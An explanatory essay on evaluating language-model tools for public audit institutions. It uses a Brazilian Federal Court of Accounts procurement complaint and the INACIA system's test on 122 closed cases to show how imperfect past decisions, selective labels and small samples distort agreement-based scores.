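# Testing AI audit tools on closed public-sector cases

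## What an audit institution decides and what a closed case contains

A supreme audit institution is the national body that audits a government's spending and administration. Its auditors read accounts, contracts and tender files and look for irregularities, meaning breaches of laws, rules or sound management. When the institution finishes work on a case, it records its decision and closes the case, and over the years it builds up an archive of closed cases. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can read such files and draft parts of the auditors' paperwork. Developers can test a tool of this kind by running it on the archived documents and comparing its output with what people decided at the time. How much they learn depends on what kind of decision the archive holds and which papers are filed with it.

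### Audit offices and audit courts

Some supreme audit institutions (SAIs) are offices and others are courts. An audit office reports its findings and recommends changes, and parliament, ministries or prosecutors then decide whether to act. An audit court can carry out the same audits and also pass judgment. *Principles of jurisdictional activities of SAIs* (2019), a standard from INTOSAI, the international association of these institutions, identifies personal liability as the difference. A court can make an official repay a loss or pay a fine, and its judgments are enforceable. *Overview of the INTOSAI-P 50*, a commentary on the standard in INTOSAI Journal, says that an institution that only made proposals "would not quite be a court".

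An audit institution with power over individuals has duties that resemble those of a trial. Under the INTOSAI standard, an accused official has a right to see every document submitted to the judges, and the decision must state its grounds and be open to challenge. The judges must not have taken part in the investigation. This matters when testing a tool on the file later, because one group investigated, a different group decided, and both left something in writing.

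Audit courts also do a lot of work that ends without a judgment. For EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), twelve audit institutions, including the French and Italian courts, examined how well prepared their governments were for AI. They found that fewer than half of the countries had a clearly defined AI budget, and recommended that governments make this spending easier to trace.

Auditors usually sort their work into financial, compliance and performance audits. In a financial audit, they check whether a body's accounts present its finances correctly. In a compliance audit, they check whether it followed the laws, budgets and contracts that bind it. In a performance audit, they assess whether a programme achieved its purpose, and at what cost. Compliance questions often have yes-or-no answers that a tester can compare with a tool's. Performance audits end in judgements on which two competent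 teams might well differ, so their archives are harder to use for testing.

Many institutions also take complaints from outside. At Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts (Tribunal de Contas da União, or TCU), individuals, companies and public agencies can report misuse of federal money. *INACIA* (Pereira, Assumpcao and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a language-model system built for the court, estimates that one case takes about 30 hours of work before it reaches the judges, and that about 2,000 cases a year fall within the system's scope. The cases are almost entirely text and follow a fixed route, which makes them a natural first target for automation.

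### One complaint, from filing to ruling

In October 2023 a regional labour court in the state of Minas Gerais held an online auction for a security guard contract, at an estimated price of 25.9 million reais. One firm, TBI Segurança, typed a bid of 22,705 reais and said it had meant to bid 22,705,000. The auction site requires bidders to confirm any bid below half the estimate, and then gives them fifteen seconds to delete it. TBI confirmed the bid, failed to delete it and blamed a fault in the site.

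The labour court cancelled the auction because it was unsure whether there had been a fault. Two rivals appealed against the cancellation, and TBI filed counter-arguments. After the state company behind the site reported that it had found no error, the court reinstated the auction and rejected TBI's bid. The official in charge had overlooked the counter-arguments, which were in a compressed folder on a screen that nobody at the court had ever opened.

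TBI complained to the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), alleging a system fault, excessive formalism and a breach of its right to be heard. It wanted the auction suspended at once. TCU's published record, *TC 040.144/2023-2* (2024), cites the papers by item number, so a reader can follow the file as it grows. Items 1 to 21 are the complaint and its evidence, including the tender notice, the log of bids and the neglected counter-arguments.

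The auditors first check admissibility, which means deciding whether the court should hear the complaint. Pereira and colleagues list five conditions. The complainant must have standing, the matter must fall within the court's jurisdiction, there must be enough evidence, the public must have an interest in the case, and the text must be clear. TBI's complaint passed. In their first note (item 28), the auditors dismissed the alleged fault but left three suspicions open. These were that the official should have struck out the absurd bid, that she had ignored the counter-arguments, and that documents were missing from the public websites. The file also contains screen captures from the auditors' own search of those sites.

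They proposed to hear the labour court before doing anything else. The reporting judge, who prepares a case for his colleagues, thought this would take too long because the auction was still running. He suspended the auction on 23 February 2024 (item 38), and the full court endorsed the order five days later (item 41).

Items 47 to 51 contain the labour court's reply. The court argued that bidding had continued after the mistaken bid and that the runner-up's price was almost 14% below the estimate. It added that its staff had since read the counter-arguments and found nothing in them that would have changed the result.

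The next document, the auditors' draft (in Portuguese, the *instrução*, item 58), matters most for testing. For each suspicion, it sets out the reply and analyses it, and it ends with a proposed ruling. In this case, the auditors found the complaint partly justified. The labour court had broken procurement law by reading the counter-arguments late, but the delay had harmed nobody. The auditors proposed lifting the suspension and sending the labour court a notice to prevent another such delay.

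On 15 May 2024 TCU's judges decided otherwise and ordered the labour court to annul the auction. The reporting judge agreed that the counter-arguments would probably have changed nothing, but held that deciding without reading them violated a fundamental right of the bidder. He saw no bad faith or gross error, so no official was held personally liable.

The closed file therefore contains two professional answers to the same question, the draft and the ruling, written from nearly the same papers. A letter from the labour court and a federal judge's decision (items 60 and 61) arrived after the draft. Someone who builds a test has to choose one of the two answers as the reference label, the recorded human answer against which the tool's answer is scored. A tool that proposes to lift the suspension is right if the label is the draft and wrong if it is the ruling.

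An appeal can add a third answer. According to *Rito processual*, a one-page chart of procedure at TCU, the audit court, an appeal goes to a separate unit of auditors and a new reporting judge drawn by lot. The prosecutor attached to the court usually gives an opinion too. Once the appeal is decided, there is generally no further appeal on the merits.

Even a finished appeal may not settle the rule for later cases. TCU's *TC 011.708/2026-3* (2026) recounts how, in 2024, one chamber of the court told the federal roads department to stop deducting points from bidders for past penalties until the government had issued regulations. The department appealed and lost in February 2026. Meanwhile, it had put the same clause into another tender, and an industry association complained. The auditors relied on the two earlier rulings to propose a suspension, but the new reporting judge, who did not sit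 in that chamber, interpreted the statute the opposite way. In July 2026 he proposed that the full court reject the complaint. In a separate opinion, also in the file, the judge who had written the 2024 ruling opposed him.

### What the tools do with such a file

Developers give language models four main tasks in this work, and the guard auction shows how much they differ. The simplest is extracting facts, such as the agency, the contract value, the tender's stage, and what the complainant alleges and wants. The answers are in the documents, so a second reader can check them in minutes.

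Retrieval of rules and precedents is hard to score because a search tool can return a precedent that is on topic but does not apply to the case. When the court demanded a reply from the labour court, it cited a 2020 ruling that requires officials to strike out absurdly low bids. That ruling concerned auctions with a sealed final round, where the lowest open bid determines who may enter, so one absurd bid can shut out serious competitors. The guard auction had no sealed round, so the auditors concluded that the precedent did not apply.

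A third task is flagging risks, for example that an agency never read a bidder's defence. Outside complaint work, this often means searching thousands of payments or tenders for unusual ones, and institutions also use older kinds of machine learning for it. The last task is drafting recommendations, which draws on all the others. INACIA, the Brazilian system, produces a draft for an auditor to accept, correct or discard. Two good drafts can have almost no sentences in common, so testers must first decide which points in them count.

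### Kinds of test and how to count the results

Running a tool on closed cases and comparing its output with what people decided is called retrospective validation. It needs no new casework and puts no live decision at risk. There are three main alternatives:

- In a constructed test, the testers write or alter a case themselves, so they know which irregularity is in it.
- In a silent trial, the tool runs on open cases, whose outcome nobody knows yet, and the people who decide them do not see its output.
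- In live use they do see it, and may lean on it even when other evidence speaks against it, a tendency known as automation bias.

Whichever test they choose, the results usually end up as counts. Suppose that a tool reads 100 closed complaints (the numbers are invented) and flags those in which it finds an irregularity:

| | Record: irregularity | Record: none | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool: flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
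| Tool: not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the tool's flags that the record confirms, here 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of recorded irregularities that the tool flagged, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. Raising one tends to lower the other. A tool that flagged all 100 complaints would have a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.20. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.67 here. When precision and recall are far apart, F1 stays close to the lower one.

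None of these three figures uses the 70 complaints in which neither the tool nor the record showed an irregularity. Simple agreement does, and it is higher, at 85 cases out of 100. But a tool that never flagged anything would agree with the record in 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. If the tool had assigned its 25 flags at random, it would on average have matched the record on 5% of cases as irregular (0.25 × 0.20) and on 60% as clean (0.75 × 0.80), or 65% in total. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance, which is (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or 0.57, for this tool and zero for one that never flags anything.

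Precision and recall measure the tool's output against the record, which is assumed to be correct. Kappa measures how far the two agree without assuming that either is correct, which is why researchers also use it to compare one human auditor with another.

### How far audit bodies have got

For their OECD working paper *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit* (May 2026), Heyaca and Pallotta consulted 15 institutions across 14 countries and the European Union. They describe adoption as still at an early stage, with a growing number of experiments and a gap between pilot projects and tools that work at scale.

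Digital Watch reports in *OECD finds audit institutions are building AI capacity but struggling to scale* that, of the 15 institutions consulted, 67% had a formal AI strategy, 80% had internal guidelines and 87% trained their staff. The share with at least one AI tool in production was also 87% (13 institutions). However, a single tool was enough to be counted, and the uses in the survey include summarising and translating documents, which are far simpler than proposing a ruling. Many of the tools were small or still being tested. The institutions also came from selected countries, so they are not a random sample of the world's audit bodies.

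Heyaca and Pallotta name mostly practical obstacles: fragmented data systems, too little in-house technical expertise, and rules on AI that are still changing. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) identifies another obstacle for governments in general. Agencies struggle to measure what their AI tools achieve, which contributes to a proliferation of pilots with little prospect of growing. An audit institution is better placed than most agencies to measure this, since it already has thousands of closed cases to compare results against.

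## What agreement with a past decision measures

When an audit institution runs a tool on its closed cases, it learns how often the tool matches the recorded decision, but it wants to know how often the tool is correct. Three things can differ: whether an irregularity existed, what the auditors or judges recorded, and what the tool outputs. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a framework for algorithms that support human decisions, similarly separates the outcome people care about, the stand-in for it in the data, and the decision a person made. In an audit archive, the stand-in and the decision are usually the same document, so any mistake in the decision is also a mistake in the answers used to score the tool.

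### How often two fallible parties agree

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a tender broke the law. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the tool is right and *h* the share in which the human is right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the tool is no more likely to err on the cases the human got wrong than on the rest. Both are then right in *ah* of the cases and both wrong in (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*). With only two possible answers, two wrong answers always match, so:

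agreement = *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)

If an audit tool and the human who made the past decisions are each right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, and their errors are independent, they agree in 82% of cases: both are right in 81% and both are wrong in 1%. Someone who treated the human's decisions as the truth would conclude that the tool errs in 18% of cases, when it errs in 10%. Even a perfect tool would agree with the human in only 90% of cases.

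An institution that knows how accurate its records are can run the calculation backwards. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) does this for human checkers who reject some good answers and accept some bad ones. If the checker errs equally often in both directions, the correction becomes:

*a* = (agreement + *h* − 1) ÷ (2*h* − 1)

With 82% agreement and records that are 90% right, the formula recovers the tool's accuracy of 90%. If the records are right only half the time, the formula divides by zero, because agreement would be 50% however accurate the tool was.

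The result depends heavily on the assumption about errors. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) corrects scores by assuming instead that a tool is as likely to match a wrong label as a right one. With the same 82% agreement and 90% label accuracy, the tool's accuracy would then be 75.6% (0.82 × 0.90 + 0.18 × 0.10). Without any assumption about errors, the tool's accuracy could be anywhere from 72%, if it repeated every human error, to 92%, if it avoided them all.

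It is a warning sign if a tool agrees with the records more often than the records are right, because the tool must then be repeating some human errors. If the records are right in 90% of cases and the tool agrees with them in 95%, it must have repeated a human error in at least 5% of all cases.

### A perfect tool and a copying tool

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 cases, of which 300 are truly irregular. The auditors flagged 210 of the irregular cases and 35 sound ones. The record therefore has 245 flags and is wrong about 125 cases, because the auditors missed 90 irregularities and raised 35 false alarms.

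A perfect tool flags all 300 irregular cases and nothing else. It agrees with the auditors on the 210 irregular cases they found and the 665 sound cases they left alone, 875 cases in all, or 87.5%. Measured against the auditors' record, its precision is 70% (210 of 300) and its recall is 85.7% (210 of 245). Its precision equals the share of irregular cases the auditors found, and its recall equals the share of their flags that were correct.

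A tool that copies every error the auditors made scores 100% on all three measures. An intermediate case is a tool that misses the same 90 irregularities as the auditors but raises none of their false alarms.

| Tool | Truly correct | Agreement with record | Precision against record | Recall against record |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect | 100% | 87.5% | 70.0% | 85.7% |
| Repeats only the misses | 91.0% | 96.5% | 100% | 85.7% |
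| Copies every error | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Agreement ranks the tools in exactly the reverse of their true order.

Medical regulators faced this problem long ago, when makers of new diagnostic tests compared them with older tests that were unreliable. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) points out that a new test can agree poorly with the old one because it is better or because it is worse, and that statistics cannot determine which. The guidance reserves the term "sensitivity", the medical name for recall, for comparisons with the best available method of establishing the truth. For comparisons with anything less, it recommends "positive percent agreement", which is calculated the same way but does not imply accuracy.

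Agreement also changes with the share of irregular cases. In an FDA example, quadrupling the number of healthy patients raises overall agreement between two tests from 95.9% to 97.5% and lowers positive percent agreement from 90.9% to 76.8%, without any change to either test. The same would happen in the audit archive if only 100 of the 1,000 cases were irregular and the auditors still found 70% of them and flagged 5% of the sound ones. The perfect tool would then agree with the record in 92.5% of cases, but its recall against the record would drop to 60.9%. Two institutions therefore cannot compare their tools' scores without knowing how common irregularities are in each archive.

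An imperfect record distorts the results less when one institution compares two tools on the same cases. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* describes a simulation in which the bias in the difference between two medical tests was often fairly small, and was strong only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other did not. An audit institution could easily create that situation by comparing a model trained on its own past decisions with one that works from the statutes. The first model would score better because repeating the institution's mistakes would count as being correct.

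### Why re-examining the disagreements is not enough

Experts can find mistakes in old decisions by re-reading the cases where the tool and the record differ. However, correcting the record for those mistakes and scoring the tool again is not a valid way to measure the tool.

If the experts are always right, this correction gives all three tools above a score of 100%. The perfect tool disagrees with the record in 125 cases, and the experts side with it every time. The tool that repeats the misses disagrees in 35 cases, and the experts side with it in all of them, but it still overlooks 90 irregularities. The copying tool never disagrees, so the experts have no cases to review and its score stays at 100%, although it gets 125 cases wrong.

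The FDA advises against discrepant resolution, the practice of re-examining only the cases on which a new test and an old one disagree. In its example, the two tests agree on 211 of 220 patients, and a definitive test shows that the new test was right about eight of the other nine. Revising the results accordingly raises agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 patients on whom they agreed, so re-examining the disagreements could reveal only one of the new test's eight errors. The procedure can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse, so even replacing the definitive test with a coin toss would raise the agreement rate.

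Researchers who evaluate language models still recheck only the disputed cases. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had two models judge whether summaries contained claims that the source article did not support. The smaller of their two datasets had 235 summaries. Two people, who could see the original label and the models' reasons, re-judged the 41 summaries on which the models and the label did not all agree. The researchers treated the other 194 labels as true, and measured accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points for one model and 8.5 for the other. Some of the original labels probably were wrong, but nobody checked the other 194 for errors that the models and the annotators shared.

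*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reports that a review of disputed answers traced 28.6% of one model's supposed errors, and 41.9% of another's, to the human annotators. It warns against raising the models' accuracy scores to correct for this, because the annotators may also have erred where the models agreed with them.

The expected number of shared errors depends on how closely the two parties' errors are linked. If one errs in 10% of cases and the other in 5%, independent errors coincide in only 0.5% of cases. If the second party errs only where the first does, they coincide in 5%, ten times as many, with no change in either party's accuracy. The example comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which compared how 15 language models judged the same claims. In one set-up, which used the models' internal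 activity instead of their written answers, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, so adding a second model as a checker is a weak defence.

An AI audit tool and a human auditor are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Both read the same file, in which an invoice for goods that never arrived can look correct. A tool trained on earlier decisions may also have learned to overlook the things the institution tends to miss.

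To estimate how many errors the tool and the record share, someone has to re-check at least a random sample of the cases on which they agree. In the example, the auditors and the tool that repeats their misses left the same 755 cases unflagged, 90 of which are irregular. A random 100 of these would contain about 12 irregular cases, which scales up to an estimate close to the true 90. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses language models to label product data for online shops, reports a check of this kind. An expert reviewed 400 labels on which two automated procedures agreed, overturned 12 and was unsure about six. All 12 were among the 300 labels on which the models' vote had been split. The sample included a fixed number of split and unanimous votes, so the 3% overturn rate can't be applied to the full dataset without weighting each group by its real size.

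The re-check must also be better than the original review, because a colleague who skims the same papers may well miss the same thing. The FDA insists that the re-check use the best available method. For an audit, that might mean taking more time, requesting missing documents or visiting the site.

### Cases that nobody examined

All of this assumes that each case has a recorded answer. Most government payments and contracts have none, because no auditor ever looked at them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this gap in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their main example. Judges decide which defendants to release before trial, and only those released can show whether they would return to court, so the known outcomes are not a random sample.

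The gap affects a test in only one direction. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made small loans. When its model would have refused a loan that a loan officer had approved, the repayment data showed which was right. But there was no repayment data for loans that the officer had refused and the model would have approved. In audits, the problem arises when a tool flags something that the auditors left alone.

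Suppose a ministry made 10,000 payments. Auditors examined 1,000 and found 200 irregular. A tool flags 600 payments. The auditors had examined 250 of these and found 150 irregular, so the tool's precision on the examined payments is 150 out of 250, or 60%. Nobody examined the other 350 flagged payments. The tool's overall precision could be anywhere from 25%, if all of those payments are sound, to 83%, if all are irregular. Recall is even less certain, because any of the thousands of payments that the auditors didn't examine and the tool didn't flag could be irregular.

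Having experts re-read all 1,000 examined files and correct every mistake would hardly narrow the range from 25% to 83%, because the 350 payments have no audit file to re-read. D'Amour shows that, in the loan example, such a range widens with the share of applicants whom the officers refused but the model would have accepted. In an audit, the equivalent is the share of flags that fall on unexamined payments. A tool that might find something new is therefore harder to score on the archive than one that flags only payments auditors already examine.

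Statistical adjustment can help, but *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only under strong assumptions. Among cases that look alike in the data, the choice of which to examine must have been as good as random, and every type of case must have had some chance of being examined. The first assumption fails if an auditor opened a file because of an anonymous phone call that was recorded in no database. If the choice may depend on such unrecorded information, the method gives only ranges.

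Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way round the problem, which they call contraction. It relies on some judges releasing more people than others. The researchers start with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, because they know whether these defendants appeared in court. The model then picks more of them to detain until its release rate equals that of a stricter judge. The researchers compare how many of the remaining defendants failed to appear with how many of those released by the stricter judge did. An audit institution could do something similar if one team examined far more cases than another and cases reached the teams more or less by chance. It would still learn nothing about the cases that even the busiest team did not examine.

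*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) also relied on near-random assignment of cases to judges. In its simulation, a model's bail decisions could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by 42.0% without more crime. Biased outcome data can therefore support useful conclusions if the original decisions varied in a way researchers can exploit. Selecting cases at random avoids the bias directly. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) explains that, in US tax data, a random sample of audits is free of the bias that comes from choosing the riskiest returns.

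Selection also affects what a tool learns. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that a model trained only on selected cases estimates how likely a problem is among cases that a human already found suspicious. If the institution runs the model on all payments, the scores for most of them won't estimate how likely a problem is.

An archive of complaints has less of this problem than an archive of payments, because someone reads each complaint. But complaints that fail the admissibility check never get a ruling on their substance, and the hardest recent cases may also be missing because they are still open or under appeal. For diagnostic tests, the FDA accepts accuracy claims based on stored specimens only if the specimens represent the patients the test will be used on, including the unclear cases.

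### What small samples allow

Checking cases properly takes time, so tests often use few of them. A tool with a true error rate of 3% would get through 100 random cases without an error about 5% of the time (0.97 to the power of 100). So if a tool makes no errors in 100 cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual 95% standard. In general, a tool that makes no errors in *n* cases could have an error rate of up to about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes roughly 300 cases without an error.

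In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, a second model re-checked 40 decisions and agreed with all of them. By the study's calculation, the true disagreement rate could still be about 7%, more than ten times the 0.5% error rate that the check was supposed to support. The study adds that a second model's agreement is not verification, since both models may make the same mistake.

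The *n* in the rule is the number of cases in which the error could have occurred. If 20 of 100 complaints are irregular and the tool finds all 20, *n* for recall is 20, and the tool may still miss around 14% of irregularities (the rule's approximation, 3/20, gives 15%). The cases must also be independent and randomly sampled. Twenty complaints about the same clause in one agency's tenders are closer to one independent case than to 20.

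Agreement figures are least reliable for subgroups. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, tested an automatic scorer on 288 answers from language models and obtained an F1 of 0.916. The scorer's false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3%, depending on how the question to the model was worded. The 33.3% came from seven errors in 21 answers, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 17% and 55%, and the differences between wordings were not statistically reliable. An institution that split 288 cases by ministry or type of contract would have the same problem. Its average may hide large differences between subgroups, and the subgroups would be too small to confirm them.

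Choosing a sample for its difficulty also distorts the result. For one wording in Crayton's study, precision was 66.7% in a sample with many hard cases and 95.8% in a balanced one. Hard cases are useful for finding the ways a tool fails, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it fails.

Larger samples reduce random error but not bias. In the 1,000-case archive, the perfect tool's 87.5% agreement has a margin of error of about two points either way. With 100,000 cases and the same rate of human error, the margin would shrink to 0.2 points, but agreement would still understate the tool's accuracy by 12.5 points.

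### Whether an official decision can be wrong

A lawyer might object that the 1,000-case example assumes a list of truly irregular cases, separate from what the auditors decided, and that no such list exists. On this view, a payment is legally irregular when the competent body rules that it is, so the recorded decision is the correct answer and agreement with it measures accuracy.

An institution's decision binds people whether or not it was wise, which gives some support to the view that a decision is correct because the institution made it. But the law treats decisions as fallible. The INTOSAI standard requires an audit court to state its grounds and allow a challenge, which would make little sense if the court's rulings were automatically correct. How far the view holds depends on what the decision was about.

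Whether a supplier delivered the goods is a fact that does not depend on any ruling. In the Brazilian guard auction, the bidding site either had a fault that day or did not, regardless of the labour court's initial uncertainty. A tool that gets such a fact right is correct even if the record is wrong. However, auditors must decide on the evidence, and they may properly clear an official because the file does not prove the irregularity, even if it happened. "Not proven" is then the correct decision, but it is misleading as a label for what happened. A test therefore has to specify whether the tool should report what probably happened or what the file establishes.

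*Judging facts, judging norms*, a study of how people label data for machine learning, distinguishes labels for whether a fact is present from labels for whether a rule was broken. It criticises the common assumption that a system which predicts facts is suitable for helping people judge rule violations. This is a reason not to score a tool's factual findings against a final ruling, which also judges whether a rule was broken.

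**Legal interpretation.** The view is strongest here. When a statute is ambiguous and the highest competent body settles its meaning, a tool that proposes another reading, however well supported, is of little use to an auditor. But the answer is correct only for a particular body at a particular time. In the roads department case, a tool that followed the two earlier rulings would match the auditors and contradict the new reporting judge. The reference label should therefore name the body and date, and the test should give the tool only the law as it stood on that date.

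**Discretion.** Some questions have several lawful answers. In the guard auction, the auditors and the reporting judge disagreed on whether to hear the labour court before suspending the auction. Neither course was plainly unlawful, so the ruling did not make the auditors' proposal an error, yet a tool that sided with them would be marked wrong. A fairer test would check whether the proposal is within the range the law permits and whether the reasons support it. Kleinberg and colleagues raise a related difficulty with bail. Judges may care about things the algorithm does not predict, such as racial inequities or violent crime in particular, so a different decision may reflect a different aim.

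If a decision was later reversed, the right label depends on the reason. If the appeal judges read the same file and found a mistake, their decision should replace the earlier one as the label. If new documents arrived, the first decision may have been correct on the papers available, and a tool that reads only those papers should not lose points for reaching it. If the law changed in between, both decisions may have been right at the time.

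The absence of a reversal proves much less. An official who must repay a loss has a reason to appeal, but one whose irregularity went unnoticed does not. Appeals therefore tend to remove false accusations from the record and leave missed irregularities uncorrected. Testing a tool only on decisions that survived an appeal gives an institution more accurate positive labels but does little about the 90 missed cases in the example.

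## A test on 122 closed cases at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts

Pereira and colleagues tested INACIA, the drafting system they built for Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), on 122 complaints that the court had already closed. They compared INACIA's recommendations with those the auditors had written at the time, and the average match was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. INACIA used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and a current model would probably score higher. The test is still worth examining in detail because many of the choices that shaped its result have little to do with the model.

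### What the court had asked for

TCU issued its terms of reference in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. It wanted software that would read complaints, estimate how likely each was to succeed and help auditors write their notes. For the recommendations, it asked for a ranked list of standard passages for the auditor to choose from. TCU called a passage "possible" if it fit the case and its current stage, and "correct" if the auditor chose it. The software was to offer every possible passage and no impossible ones, with the correct passage near the top. "The complaint is justified" and "the complaint is unjustified" could both be possible in the same case. A tool scored this way gets some credit for offering a lawful option that the auditor rejected, which suits decisions that involve discretion.

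The court had about 2,000 closed procurement complaints for developers to use, but nobody had tabulated the outcomes, so the contractor would have to label them. The contractor would also lose the contract if a product missed its performance target.

The winning bid was NeuralMind and Terranova Consultoria's *Proposta de Pesquisa e Desenvolvimento Tecnológico* (2022), priced at 6.19 million reais. The two Brazilian companies promised that experts would grade free-text output by hand and that the companies' bonus would depend on the grades, but GPT-4 did the grading in the published test. The companies expected long documents to be the hardest part, because the language models of the time wrote fluent text that could be factually wrong.

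### From complaint to draft

INACIA starts with the complaint and its attachments. A free program, Apache Tika, extracts the text, and if it finds no characters, INACIA sends the file to a Microsoft service that recognises text in images. Until 2020 TCU received most complaints on paper and scanned them. According to TCU's terms of reference, the resulting text has many recognition errors and has lost the layout of its tables. These files still contain characters, however garbled, so INACIA would not send them to the Microsoft service.

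The language model then fills in a form with basic facts, such as the agency and the contract value. It works from the first two pages of the complaint. If a fact is missing there, a keyword search supplies passages from elsewhere in the file. In a separate step, the model lists the complainant's allegations and requests.

INACIA checks the court's five admissibility conditions one at a time. The model writes its own search queries, such as who may file a complaint with TCU, and runs them on the case file, the court's case law, federal statutes and internal rules. It marks a condition as met if it finds support for it and as not met otherwise, so a failed search has the same effect as a defect in the complaint.

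The model also writes a paragraph of reasons for each condition. The published example concerns an auction held by the environmental agency IBAMA. The model finds a public interest because the allegations, if true, could mean a loss of public money, restricted competition, a badly performed contract, fraud or a failed public policy. The auditors also ask whether there would be a public interest if the allegations were true, so the model addresses the right question. But the risks it lists would fit almost any complaint about a tender, and they give an auditor little to check.

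A court should suspend a tender only if the case is urgent, meaning that waiting would do harm (*periculum in mora*). The developers wrote two rules for this into the program. A case is not urgent if a contract is already signed or in force, because TCU can no longer prevent it, or if something has already delayed, suspended or cancelled the purchase. The model only establishes the facts. The program then draws the conclusion, and the model explains it in writing.

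Fixed rules are predictable and easy to inspect, but one wrong fact can reverse the answer. In the guard auction, a system that found the cancellation but missed the later reinstatement would have labeled the case not urgent. Auditors also consider the harm a suspension could do, such as leaving an agency without an essential service. Pereira and colleagues recorded this "reverse" danger in their data, but neither of the two rules covers it.

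**Legal plausibility.** The model next assesses whether the complaint looks well founded in law (*fumus boni iuris*). After searching the statutes and case law, it classifies each allegation as grounded in law, not grounded or inconclusive, then gives the whole complaint one of the same three labels. It has no fixed rule for combining, say, one strong allegation with three weak ones. The case-law search could also have revealed the answers to the model if the database included the rulings in the test cases.

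**Recommendations.** Finally, the model receives all these conclusions, along with guidelines and examples from experienced auditors, and proposes a course of action. TCU had warned in its terms of reference that an error at one stage would carry over into the next and multiply. If four stages were each right in 90% of cases and their errors were independent, all four would be right in only 66% of cases.

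### Which cases and which answers

The test cases all concerned violations of one procurement law, dated from 2019 to 2022, and contained an urgency analysis by the auditors. Pereira and colleagues chose such cases so that they could reproduce every stage of the auditors' work. This makes the cases comparable but limits what the result applies to. According to the terms of reference, procurement accounts for only about 20% of the complaints that TCU decides, and Brazil has since changed its procurement law.

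Requiring an urgency analysis may also have left few inadmissible complaints in the sample, because auditors have little reason to analyse urgency in a complaint they are about to reject. If so, a tool that declared every complaint admissible would seldom have been wrong. The authors do not say how they arrived at 122 cases, or whether these were all the cases that met their conditions.

The researchers used GPT-4 to extract 33 items from the auditors' first note on each case: 23 basic facts, five answers on admissibility, two on urgency, and one each for legal plausibility, the allegations and the recommendations. To check its work, a senior researcher extracted the same items by hand for 30 randomly chosen cases, and the researchers report that GPT-4 was 100% accurate.

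The result is reassuring, but the task was fairly easy because the note states most of the answers outright. Under the 3/*n* rule, finding no errors in 30 cases is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 10%. A match is clear for names and numbers, but for a list of recommendations it depends on how much two wordings may differ and still count as the same, and the paper gives no rule for that. The check also covered only whether GPT-4 had copied the auditors' views correctly.

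Of the 33 items, only the recommendations counted towards the final score. The developers used the others to track intermediate results and adjust the stages of the system. A low score on the recommendations could come from badly scanned text, a failed search, a wrong fact about the contract or poor drafting, and readers cannot tell which from the published results. The developers also seem to have tuned the system on the cases they later used to score it, as they describe no separate set held back for the final test. Such tuning tends to make a score higher than it would be on new cases.

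### Scoring by checklist

Two good drafts may share few words, so Pereira and colleagues scored the recommendations with a checklist. GPT-4 turned the auditor's recommendations into a list of separate points, then marked which of them appeared in INACIA's recommendations. If INACIA's recommendations contained eight of ten points, the score was 0.80. GPT-4 also did the reverse, making a checklist from INACIA's recommendations and marking which points appeared in the auditor's.

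| | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Precision | 0.592 | 0.212 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Recall | 0.401 | 0.275 | 0.059 | 1.000 |
| F1 | 0.429 | 0.225 | 0.000 | 0.933 |

F1 scores varied widely. INACIA nearly reproduced the auditor's recommendations in some cases and scored zero in at least one. Even so, if the 122 cases were a random sample, the margin of error on the mean F1 would be only about 0.04 either way. Applying the F1 formula to the mean precision and mean recall in the table gives 0.478. The reported mean of 0.429 is lower because it averages the F1 scores of individual cases, and a case with very low precision or recall has a low F1 even if the other is high.

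The meaning of the first two rows is less clear. The paper's description of its method defines precision as how consistent INACIA's text is with the auditor's, and recall as the reverse. Precision would then be the share of the auditor's points that INACIA included, which most researchers call recall. The discussion of the results describes precision the same way, as the share of checklist points found in INACIA's text, but it also describes recall as the share of the auditor's points found in INACIA's text. Both descriptions refer to the same quantity, which cannot be both 59% and 40%.

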